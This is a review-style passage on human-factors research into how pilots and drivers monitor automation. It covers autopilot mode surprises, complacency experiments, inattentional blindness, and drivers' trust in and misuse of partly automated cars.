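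The program needed only a description with six variables and about ten rules to find this sequence. Crow and colleagues used it to check that a descending aircraft never switches to the climbing mode, and it produced the sequence as a counterexample. They then gave the program a pilot's model without this rare switch, on the grounds that pilots would have forgotten it, and the program found the same sequence as a disagreement between the model and the autopilot's behaviour. The program found no problem in a second design, in which the autopilot stays in its mode and just reduces the rate of descent. Airbus had already made that change and offered it to its customers. Crow and colleagues described their example as an after-the-fact reconstruction, so it shows only that the method could have caught the fault.

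They also report on a study that Javaux was carrying out for Airbus on the larger A340. He asked seven Airbus instructors and test pilots to consider 268 possible mode changes and rate, from 1 to 4, how important it was for safety that pilots know each condition for them. Conditions with an average above 2.5 went into a "minimal safe mental model", the least that a pilot has to know. For engaging both autopilots, the experts thought pilots should know about the two buttons, the approach mode and the permitted speeds. They gave only 1.5 each to the limits on the aircraft's pitch and bank during engagement.

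This study examined what pilots need to know, not what they will remember. The experts agreed about some mode changes and differed widely about others. They said they had searched their memories for incidents in which not knowing about a condition had been dangerous. Crow and colleagues point out that this method is not systematic and missed the A320's unexpected climb. Because the experts had learned much of what they knew from experience, their judgment has the same gaps as the pilots' own.

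Low-rated conditions can matter. In *Conception des pilotes automatiques et Facteurs Humains*, Javaux (2005) discussed an airliner that crashed into the sea near Sharm el-Sheikh in January 2004. Shortly after take-off it entered an abnormal attitude, outside the range in which the autopilot would engage, and the captain seemed to keep trying to engage it. While the inquiry was still under way, Javaux suggested that the captain either had not realised how abnormal the attitude was or did not know, or had forgotten, that the autopilot could not work in it. If the second suggestion is right, the captain was missing the same kind of condition that the A340 experts had rated 1.5. Javaux's account does not settle which it was, and the first would be a problem of perception, which a list of forgotten rules could not predict.

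Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, proposed a program that would start with an accurate description of the automation, such as one taken from the instruction manual. It would then shorten the description using the two simplifications in Javaux's theory of forgetting, which a computer can apply consistently. A model checker would compare the shortened description with the real design. If they disagreed, the designers would change the automation and repeat the process until the automation was regular enough for the shortened description to predict its behaviour correctly.

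Rushby did not need the shortened model to match any particular pilot. He believed that most of the surprises in the literature came from designs so bad that no plausible model could represent them accurately, and that a generic pilot would be enough to find them. This answer to the question of evidence is convenient, and probably right for a gross fault such as the MD-88's, but it works less well for finer decisions. Whether a design passes depends on which conditions the program deletes, so a manufacturer choosing between two decent designs would want to know that real pilots forget the same conditions.

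Researchers in Oldenburg, Germany, built something close to what Rushby had in mind, using a different theory of why people simplify. In *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*, Lüdtke and Möbus (2005) had a simulated pilot practise a correct procedure until the procedure degraded, then used formal verification to find every error the degraded procedure could cause. They studied the autopilot of a small aircraft, the Piper Cheyenne, at a Lufthansa training centre. Javaux advised on related modelling in a European project from 2003 to 2005, and the Oldenburg group's later simulated pilot developed from that project.

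Learned carelessness means that people stop taking a precaution after taking it many times without needing it. Skipping it saves effort, and since nothing bad follows, they skip it again. In Javaux's theory, pilots forget a condition because memory stores a shorter rule, whereas careless pilots might still be able to state the precaution if asked. The two theories mostly predict the same omissions but imply different remedies, because reminding pilots of a rule should help those who have forgotten it more than those who have stopped bothering.

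In *Cognitive Modelling of Pilot Errors and Error Recovery in Flight Management Tasks*, Lüdtke, Osterloh and colleagues (2010) applied the idea to a future cockpit in which pilots and controllers exchange route changes by data link. After sending a change to the controller, the pilots must check the reply for further alterations before activating it. In the test scenario, a faulty fuel pump limits the aircraft to 10,000 feet, but one reply contains an altitude of 11,000 feet. A pilot who has never found an unexpected alteration in earlier replies may have stopped checking, and would then send the aircraft back above the limit. The researchers also gave their simulated pilot a tendency to stay absorbed in one demanding task, here dealing with an approaching thunderstorm, which could delay the discovery of the mistake. They treated the simulated pilot's behaviour as detailed hypotheses, to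 be compared later with human pilots' behaviour in the same scenario.

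## Why people miss behaviour they do not expect, studies since 1993

The simulated pilot that Lüdtke and colleagues built could miss an altered altitude because it had stopped checking the controller's replies. Real people may also look straight at a display without taking in what it shows, take it in but settle on a harmless explanation, or understand what has happened only when little time is left to act. An experiment that records only whether someone missed a failure can't distinguish between these cases. Recording eye movements shows whether the person looked, and an interview afterwards gives some idea of how they interpreted what they saw.

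### Not looking

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than is warranted, so that people notice failures late or not at all. Safety specialists had long blamed it for aircraft incidents. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, reported what they believed was the first measurement of its effects under controlled conditions.

The 24 participants did three tasks at once on a computer screen. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer moved from its normal position. If the system detected the shift, a red light came on and the system corrected the fault in four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press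 a key.

For some participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the other 11 blocks, people whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed. After the fourth block they caught over 80%, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant-reliability group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

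People whose automation always missed 7 faults did no better or worse than those whose automation always missed 2, so these results suggest that changes in reliability mattered more than its level. But the groups were small enough to hide a moderate difference, and later work does find an effect of level. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

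The better-known account is a 1993 paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, apparently about the same experiment. It also reports that when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So people missed failures when other work competed for their attention, not simply because the monitoring was automated.

Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted the effect of constant reliability from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a view of a device when they first meet it and each similar encounter strengthens that view. The laboratory studies of control suggest something similar about learning from a narrow range of cases. However, their experiment did not measure anyone's view of the automation, and people may also monitor badly because monitoring is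 hard work. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested whether detection declines over a long watch because people withdraw their effort. They measured workload and stress during two kinds of monitoring task, and concluded that detection declines because people run short of the capacity for effortful attention.

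Most automation in use is far more reliable than a machine that misses two faults every ten minutes. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, either early or late. Only about half of the people doing all three jobs noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it late in the session than early. These rates are imprecise because each person gives only a single yes or no. If 6 people out of 12 notice a failure, the true rate could easily be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used a single failure over three sessions, and Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey count their work as a replication in a 2010 review.

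That review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both beginners and experts become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, covering 18 experiments, found that people with more automation performed better and had less to do while it worked, but performed worse when it failed. Specialists call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Sebok and Wickens (2017), in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction*, built this effect into software that predicts operators' performance. One such tool's predictions ranked three flight computer designs in the same order as experts had. Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that they did not find the trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator.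 Professional crews running a whole plant may have ways of keeping track of it that a student at a screen lacks.

Researchers also describe a first-failure effect, in which people handle the first failure of a reliable system worse than later ones. For example, the constant-reliability group improved after the automation stopped altogether. An experiment that averages over many failures will therefore understate how often people miss the first one, which matters most to someone whose machine has never failed.

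### Where pilots look, and why

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who worked on aviation displays, proposed a model of where people direct their eyes. It scores each place they could look:

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

S is salience, how strongly changes in a place attract the eye, and EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it. EX is expectancy, how often the person expects something new there, and V is the value of knowing about it. The lowercase letters are weights. P(A) is the probability of attending to the place, although it works more like a score for comparing places. A person monitoring ideally would ignore salience and effort and consider only expectancy and value.

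Expectancy comes mostly from experience. Airspeed varies all the time, so a pilot who looks at it nearly always learns something. A mode label may stay the same for many minutes, and a glance at it usually confirms what the pilot already believed. This makes a mistaken expectation hard to correct, because missing one change gives the pilot no reason to look for the next.

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and published the results in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines took part. During the flight, controllers changed the runway, the cruising altitude and the route, so that the pilots had to leave automatic modes and get back into them. The researchers also displayed a false mode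 label three times, twice for the autopilot's vertical mode and once for the autothrottle.

The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the labels that showed what the automation was doing. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had actually engaged, and often missed changes the autopilot made by itself. The buttons that select a mode are on a panel under the windscreen, away from the labels that show which mode is engaged. Mumaw also noted that nobody gave pilots clear guidance on how to monitor an automated cockpit.

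Pilots who don't look at the labels may still know the mode. In another eye-tracking study, from 2006, Björklund and colleagues found that crews relied little on the labels but used various other strategies to keep track of the autopilot. A pilot who has just heard a colleague announce the mode may not need to read it. Such announcements help less with a change that nobody in the cockpit has commanded or noticed.

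### Looking without seeing

In other cases, the 747 pilots looked at a label but did not think about it enough to work out what the aircraft would do next. Gaps in their knowledge contributed, as in Sarter and Woods's earlier studies. Mumaw and Billman warn in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that eye-tracking data can mislead, because people may look at an indication without understanding it, and may be aware of something they have not looked at.

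Complacency seems to involve more than where people look. Merritt and colleagues report that two groups of researchers put the automated task in the middle of the screen, and people still missed the failures. Some drivers of partly automated cars also crashed even though they were watching the road.

Inattentional blindness is a person's failure to notice something in plain view because their attention is on something else. In a 1999 experiment by Simons and Chabris, people counted the passes in a film of a ball game, and about half failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the players. Neither the counting nor the gorilla resembled anything in people's ordinary work, so the result might not apply to experts doing familiar tasks.

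In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for the small lumps that can indicate lung cancer, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average lump. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. None of 25 people without medical training noticed it, so expertise may have helped a little, but it did not stop most of the radiologists from missing the gorilla.

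In 2021, Williams and colleagues published a version of the gorilla study in which the lung scan contained a large breast tumour, which, unlike a gorilla, would be harmful to miss. About two-thirds of the radiologists asked to look for lung lumps failed to report the tumour, compared with only about 3% of those asked to report any abnormality. The tumour was equally visible to both groups, so the difference came almost entirely from what they were looking for. A pilot who checks a display to see whether the aircraft is still climbing might miss a changed mode label for the same reason.

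"Blindness" may be too strong a word. Nartker and colleagues reported in 2025, from experiments with some 25,000 people, that those who denied noticing an unexpected object could still answer questions about its colour, shape or position better than chance. They appeared to have seen something but been reluctant to say so. This resembles the dispute over implicit learning, where better tests also uncovered knowledge that people had not reported. People also notice some things they don't expect. Wallisch and colleagues found in 2023 that an unexpected object was much easier to notice if it moved fast, but letters that vanish from a display, as three did in the MD-88, have no movement to draw attention.

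People miss rare things more often, even when they know what to look for. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a little like X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%.

Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that people might be seeing the rare targets but pressing the "nothing there" key out of habit. When they let participants correct their last answer, participants no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe repeated the test with more realistic images of luggage, and people still missed rare targets even though they could correct their answers. Hasty key presses probably explain some of the misses in simple displays but not those in difficult ones.

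The evidence from experts is also mixed. In 2003, Gur and colleagues had radiologists read sets of chest images in a laboratory, varied how common abnormalities were from 2% to 28%, and found no significant effect. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers. Results from ordinary work deserve more weight here because people who know they are in an experiment may expect to find something.

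Wolfe and Van Wert argued in 2010 that when targets are rare, people search differently in two ways. People give up sooner on pictures that seem empty, so they may never look at the target. They also demand stronger evidence before saying a target is there, so they may look at a faint target and dismiss it.

### Explaining away

Someone who demands strong evidence of a rare event may be reasoning well. Suppose a system has a fault on 1 occasion in 1,000, and a certain odd reading appears on 60% of occasions with a fault and 3% of those without. The reading is then 20 times more likely when there is a fault. Out of 100,000 occasions, 100 will involve a fault, and the reading will appear on 60 of them. It will also appear on 2,997 of the other 99,900. Only 60 of the 3,057 odd readings, or about 2%, come from a fault.

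So a person who sees the reading and thinks "it's probably nothing" will be right 98 times out of 100. They should still check if ignoring a real fault would be more than about 50 times as bad as the effort of checking.

A second odd reading that is independent of the first and equally strong evidence raises the chance of a fault to 29%, and a third raises it to 89%. A person who judges each reading separately, starting from 1 in 1,000 every time, will dismiss all three. But if the three readings come from the same sensor, they may share a single harmless cause, in which case the chance of a fault may barely rise.

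The fault rate of 1 in 1,000 applies to the conditions in which the person has used the system, and the rate may differ under new ones. If faults occur on 1 occasion in 20 under the new conditions, a fault is slightly more likely than not after the same single reading. The person may have reasoned correctly from everything they have seen and still be wrong to dismiss the reading, because they don't know that the conditions matter.

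The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995, about 17 miles off course. The NTSB found that the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose the previous day, within an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda. The GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. Small letters on the receiver's display indicated the switch, and the autopilot kept steering by the estimates.

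On the second evening the chief officer saw a radar echo about when and where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. He took it for that buoy, but it was a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The officer on the next watch never saw the following buoy, yet told the captain that he had. Both officers had evidence of the ship's position that didn't depend on GPS, and both interpreted it to fit the position they already believed in.

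People may also fall back on a default without weighing any evidence. *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments* describes a computer model of these "habit capture" errors. The simulated person has limited mental resources and sometimes fails to recall the fact that makes the present situation different. When that happens, they act on what is normally true. An officer who forgets to consider whether the GPS has a signal will behave like one who has considered it and decided that it does.

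Noticing that something is wrong doesn't guarantee an explanation of any kind. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, designed an autopilot, used a formal model to find three places where it could act against the pilot's intentions, and put all three into a simulator flight for ten pilots:

- In level flight near the maximum speed, the autopilot began to climb in order to slow the aircraft. The display showed the climb in red, but eight pilots did not notice, which created a risk of collision with another aircraft.
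- When the aircraft went over its maximum speed, the autopilot disconnected. The overspeed alarm suppressed the one for the disconnection. All ten pilots noticed a problem, and three handled it wrongly.
- During a descent near the maximum speed, the autopilot levelled off. Its protection against overspeed called for a climb, but the selected altitude was below the aircraft, and levelling off was how the autopilot dealt with the contradiction. Everyone noticed, and only one pilot said he had understood why.

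The pilots' experience ranged from 55 to 12,000 hours, and the autopilot was new to all of them, so the numbers are weak evidence about airline crews on a familiar aircraft. But the levelling-off shows that a person can see everything on the display and still be unable to tell whether the cause is a malfunction, their own mistake or a rule they have never encountered.

### Recognising too late

A pilot can notice a problem and understand it correctly, but too late to correct it. For example, the crew at Bangalore realised ten seconds before impact what their autopilot was doing.

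Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested a mix-up between vertical speed mode and flight path angle mode, in which the pilot sets the slope of the descent. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in the angle mode. During one of them the experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode, which put the aircraft into a steep descent. Ten of the 12 did not detect it before the aircraft was well below its path. (This is probably the 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans describes, although his count is 11.)

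Such an error leaves the pilot little time to respond. An aircraft flying at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope descends about 740 feet a minute. At 3,000 feet a minute, it will be nearly 400 feet below its path after ten seconds. A pilot who checks the vertical speed every 20 seconds, as the monitoring model would predict for a value that rarely changes unexpectedly, will see the error on the next glance but may be too late to correct it.

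People often recognise unexpected behaviour late because they seldom look. Johnson and Pritchett's count cannot show how many of the ten had not yet looked, and how many had seen the high rate of descent but not yet understood it.

### Can it be sensible to look so seldom?

NASA's manual for classifying incident reports describes complacency as involving an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers had not shown that this assumption was unjustified. Anyone with several things to watch must leave each unwatched some of the time. Even a person who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some brief, rare failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out the best schedule for looking and show that people looked less often than that schedule requires.

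Such a calculation might use the gauge-watching experiment, where each fault that the automation missed lasted 10 seconds. Suppose that one glance is enough to see a fault, which is optimistic because the pointers moved constantly. Then someone who looks every 10 seconds will catch every fault, and someone who looks every 30 seconds will catch a third of them.

When the automation misses 2 faults in ten minutes, a person who looks every 10 seconds makes 60 glances to catch them, or 30 per fault. This is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more harm than taking 30 glances away from the other tasks. When the automation misses 7 faults, each catch takes about 9 glances. At either level of reliability, the best schedule is to look every 10 seconds if a missed fault does more harm than 30 glances, and never to look if it does less harm than 9.

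The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, and also to catch every fault the automation missed. They did not say how much of one goal to sacrifice for the other, so a participant who mostly ignored the gauges might reasonably claim to have followed the first instruction.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addressed the objection by assigning costs to different ways of dividing attention in this kind of task. The best way of dividing attention was also the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people using automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their efficiency improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

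Defenders of the complacency explanation have two good replies. The first is that in the original experiment, people whose automation varied in reliability caught far more faults than the constant-reliability group and did no worse on the joystick and fuel tasks. The constant-reliability group could apparently have checked the automation more often without doing measurably worse on its other tasks. That weakens the idea that the group was making a sensible trade-off, although checking more often takes effort, and a study of 24 people could miss a small loss on the other tasks.

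The other reply is to measure checking directly. Merritt and colleagues point out that it is circular to infer complacency only from the errors it is supposed to explain. They cite eye-tracking research in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated task than those who caught them. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. The researchers knew which readings were needed to check each diagnosis fully, so they could count how many each person skipped. Participants checked too little by this standard, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Still, a full check is the best policy only if the errors it prevents matter more than the time it takes, and Moray and Inagaki could ask for that comparison too.

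Merritt and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Manzey conceded it may be rational to favour one's manual tasks when the automation is highly reliable. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion about rare events in general, using an economic model in which people can process only limited information and must choose which contingencies to plan for. They end up unprepared for a situation if it is improbable, if the right action in it is unrelated to the right action in normal times, and if each person gains by acting as others do. An automation failure often meets at least the first two conditions, since the right response may be unlike anything the operator normally does.

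Even a person who wanted to check the automation on the best schedule would need to know how often it fails, and they can estimate this only from their own experience or from what others tell them. If they know of no failures, the rate is still very uncertain. If an important failure occurs once in 100 hours and lasts ten seconds, a person has to look every ten seconds, or 36,000 times, to be sure of catching it. When a missed failure could kill somebody, the danger may well justify that many checks, but nobody can keep them up.

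## Drivers and partly automated cars, from adaptive cruise control to 2026

Airline pilots train for weeks on their autopilot and fly with a colleague who may notice what they miss. Drivers of partly automated cars usually have an owner's manual, which they may not have read, and often watch the road alone. These drivers also far outnumber airline pilots. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that about 28% of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 could steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision.

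### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set and slows the car when necessary to keep a chosen distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver still steers. Partial automation controls speed in the same way and also steers to keep the car in its lane. On the engineers' scale from Level 0 (fully manual) to Level 5 (fully automated), adaptive cruise control is Level 1 and partial automation is Level 2. At Level 2 the driver may not need to press the pedals or turn the wheel for long stretches, but must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment, sometimes without a warning from the car.

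A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Tesla designed its standard Autopilot for highways and later extended the domain to other roads with Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which was still Level 2 despite its name. A system may stay on outside its domain, so a car may steer itself for miles on a road it wasn't designed for, and the driver may see nothing wrong until something crosses the road.

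Drivers can see some of the conditions that limit the automation, including heavy rain, faded lane markings and roundabouts. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, analysed interviews with 103 Tesla users about when they or the car had switched the automation off. They often mentioned objects in the road, merging lanes, heavy traffic, bad weather and intersections. They also described switching it off because they expected it to fail, so drivers learn some limits and act on them. Nordhoff counted the reasons with a program that searched the transcripts for pairs of keywords close together, so the counts only roughly show how common each reason is.

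Other limits are harder to recognise because the driver can see the object but not what determines whether the system will respond to it. Some adaptive cruise controls will brake behind a car they have been following, but may not react to one that was already stationary when it came into range. The driver sees a stationary car in both cases. Somebody who has stopped smoothly behind hundreds of cars in traffic has good evidence that the system brakes for stopped cars, but may not realise that this depends on the cars having been moving when the system first detected them.

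Drivers cannot see the software. Some of Nordhoff's interviewees switched the automation on briefly to try a new release, or stopped using it for a while because of new bugs. After an update, a driver's experience with the old version may no longer be a good guide to what the car will do.

Drivers also form expectations before they use a system. SAE International (2018) lists news reports, articles and blogs as sources of these expectations, alongside test drives and ownership. The system's name may also shape them. Nordhoff cites a survey by Teoh in which people were more likely to think that activities such as driving with their hands off the wheel were safe when the system was called "Autopilot" than when it had any of the names used by four other manufacturers.

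### Limits that drivers were told about but never met

Beggiato and Krems reported in 2013 on what happens when such expectations are wrong. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment. Fifty-one people drove 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks, using the same adaptive cruise control. Three groups of 17 each read a different description of it beforehand.

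| Description | Trust and acceptance | Mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | The other two groups' models moved towards this group's |
| Idealised, with the problems left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Became more realistic after they met the problems |
| Included problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily | The problems that never occurred tended to drop out |

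The correctly informed drivers' trust grew, even though they met the same problems as the drivers given the idealised description. Problems reduced trust only when drivers did not expect them.

Beggiato also gave the drivers a visual task to do throughout each drive. He reasoned that drivers who expected trouble would do less of the task, so he could infer their expectations from their pace without asking them. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task as a difficult situation developed. Drivers who had not been told about the problems did so only after they had experienced one. Those who had been warned about problems that never occurred were already less watchful in the relevant situations by the second drive.

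For that third group, losing the belief was an improvement, because the warnings were false. But the same thing happened with true warnings. Beggiato and three colleagues reported a road study in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015). Fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control read about it in the owner's manual, then drove the same route with it ten times over two months. The limits they never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. A driver who never encounters a problem cannot tell from experience whether the warning about it was false or the problem is just rare.

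This is better evidence for Javaux's idea of forgetting than he had for pilots, because these drivers had read about the limits at the start and answered the same questionnaire repeatedly. But they may have remembered the manual's warning and stopped believing that it mattered.

In the road study, learning, trust and acceptance followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice changes a measure by the same proportion. The change from the first drive to the second is therefore proportionally the same as the change from the fifth to the tenth. Most of the change came early, and all three had levelled off after about five drives, or 185 km.

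Drivers' trust can settle before they have met many of the system's limits. If a limit comes up at random, once every 1,000 km on average, about five in six drivers will have reached a stable level of trust before they first meet it. Commuters who drive the same road every day may never meet a limit that depends on the road's layout.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments on whether drivers with the wrong expectation of the automation are still safe if they keep their eyes on the road. In total, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car as it followed another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

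Reminders to supervise the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes. With only 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act. In most inattentional blindness experiments, by contrast, people failed to report what was in front of them. The car had dealt with everything for half an hour, so drivers could reasonably predict that it would deal with this too, and a driver who predicts that has no reason to brake until it is nearly too late. However, the figure combines results for a bag and a stationary car. Some drivers might choose to run over a bag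 rather than swerve, so the rate for the car alone would be more informative.

Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared how people who already used adaptive cruise control and people who did not reacted when the system failed. They likewise found that the users' mental model of the system affected their reactions, while their trust in it had no detectable effect. But only 26 people took part, too few to rule out a moderate effect of trust.

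Drivers may also react late to ordinary hazards when the car is driving. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people responded later, and with less time left before a collision, under hands-off Level 2 automation than when driving manually. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed. Unlike a manual driver, a supervising driver has a reason to wait, because the car may brake by itself.

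### Five drives home from work

Most of these experiments staged a hazard within a single session. In two simulator studies in Munich in 2024, Nkusi and colleagues examined what several days of use would do, and whether it would help if the car sometimes indicated that it could not cope. In both studies, people who had never used partial automation in a city made five 25-minute drives along the same urban route, with a day or two between drives. The researchers asked them to imagine driving home after a busy day, to make the trip comfortable and to behave naturally. A tablet with a quiz, radio and videos was within reach, but before each drive the experimenter reminded them that they were responsible for monitoring the car.

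The 22 drivers in the first study had a car that handled everything on the route, including traffic lights and pedestrians. On every drive, the 23 in the second study met five situations the car could not handle. Three were always the same (two left turns across two lanes and one give-way junction), and the other two varied and included heavy rain and a parked postal van. Each time, the car sounded a signal and displayed a request to take over, and the automation switched off four seconds later.

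The simulated car let drivers take their hands off the wheel but tracked their eyes. Following current regulations and test protocols, it warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within any 30 seconds.

The unannounced failure came about 19 minutes into the fifth drive, after roughly two hours of driving in total. A construction barricade blocked the lane, with a crane behind it and a 10 km/h speed limit sign about 50 metres before it. The car did not respond to the sign or the barricade. It displayed no warning and still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, it would reach the barricade 5.79 seconds after passing the sign.

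| Measure | No limits, 22 drivers | Announced limits, 23 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Share of time looking away from the road | About 20% | About 20% |
| Drivers who intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Drivers who came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Drivers who hit the barricade | 2 | 1 |

In both groups, drivers trusted the system more before the fourth and fifth sessions than before the first. Trust tended to fall slightly between sessions and recover during the next drive, until the failure lowered it. The total time drivers spent looking away stayed level, perhaps because of the eye-tracking warnings. In the group without limits, single glances away from the road seemed to get longer over the first four drives, although Nkusi and colleagues did not test this statistically. On the fifth drive, these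 glances were shorter again, before the failure happened. The researchers suspect that people knew it was the last session and expected something unusual. If so, the study may understate how badly an unsuspecting driver would do.

Drivers who had experienced announced limits reacted sooner to the failure. A randomly chosen driver from this group would have reacted before a randomly chosen driver from the other group about 67% of the time (uncertainty range 51% to 84%). Nkusi and colleagues had considered that the opposite might happen. If a car announces its limits reliably, a driver may conclude that it always detects when it is in trouble, and wait for the signal instead of watching, which would have worked in the first four drives.

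The cause of this difference is somewhat uncertain. The researchers ran the two studies months apart and did not assign people to them at random. The group with limits had lower trust before the first drive, when nobody had yet met a limit on the road, so the experience of limits cannot explain all of the gap in trust. More of them also drove daily (35%, compared with 14% in the other group), which may have helped them to react. The difference between 8 and 4 close calls is also small enough to have arisen by chance.

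The group with limits also looked more at the instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel. Nkusi and colleagues interpret this as better monitoring. But the requests to take over also appeared there, so some of these drivers may have been watching for the next one. During the failure, the cluster would have shown that everything was normal.

At 30 km/h, a car travels 12.5 metres in 1.5 seconds, and it can stop in about 7 metres if the driver brakes firmly. Most of the drivers whose cases were counted as critical therefore still had room to stop, and they did avoid the barricade. The three collisions are more worrying because the barricade was easy to see and the car was moving slowly.

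### Owners on ordinary roads

Owners of partly automated cars use them for far longer than two hours. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) draws on the same 103 interviews, held in 2022. The interviewees had used Autopilot for 27 months on average. Many described becoming more relaxed about where they kept their eyes, hands and feet. Some had let their minds wander or fallen asleep, and some had hung weights on the steering wheel to defeat the system that checks for the driver's hands.

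Using Autopilot outside its design domain was among the three topics that came up most often. People had used it on ordinary roads, roundabouts, hills and unmarked roads, and in poor visibility. Nordhoff and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse, such as fitting weights to the steering wheel, from use that reflected misunderstanding or inexperience. Better knowledge might help drivers who misunderstand the system, but it would do little about deliberate misuse, because someone who buys a steering-wheel weight already knows the rule.

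FSD Beta had the opposite effect on some of the same people. It made mistakes often enough that 25 interviewees said it increased their workload and 19 said it increased their stress, whereas 73 said Autopilot reduced their workload. This fits the simulator result that drivers stay more alert when a car regularly needs their help, and the earlier finding that people monitor automation better when its reliability varies. But the interviewees had used FSD Beta for only about eight months, and mostly on more difficult roads, so unreliability may not be the only reason.

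These are enthusiasts' accounts of their own behaviour. The researchers recruited them through Tesla forums and social media, 91% were men, and Tesla had chosen many of the FSD Beta users for their high safety scores. The interviews are good evidence that such behaviour occurs, but a poor guide to how common it is among drivers in general.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla driver was killed while using Autopilot on a type of road it wasn't designed for. His Model S was near Williston, Florida, on a divided highway that other roads crossed at ground level. A truck turned left across its path, and the car drove under the trailer. Neither he nor the car had braked. In its 2017 report, the NTSB found that the system hadn't been designed to identify a truck crossing in front of the car. Tesla's manual said that the steering function was for highways with limited access, where such crossings shouldn't occur,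 but the car let drivers use it elsewhere.

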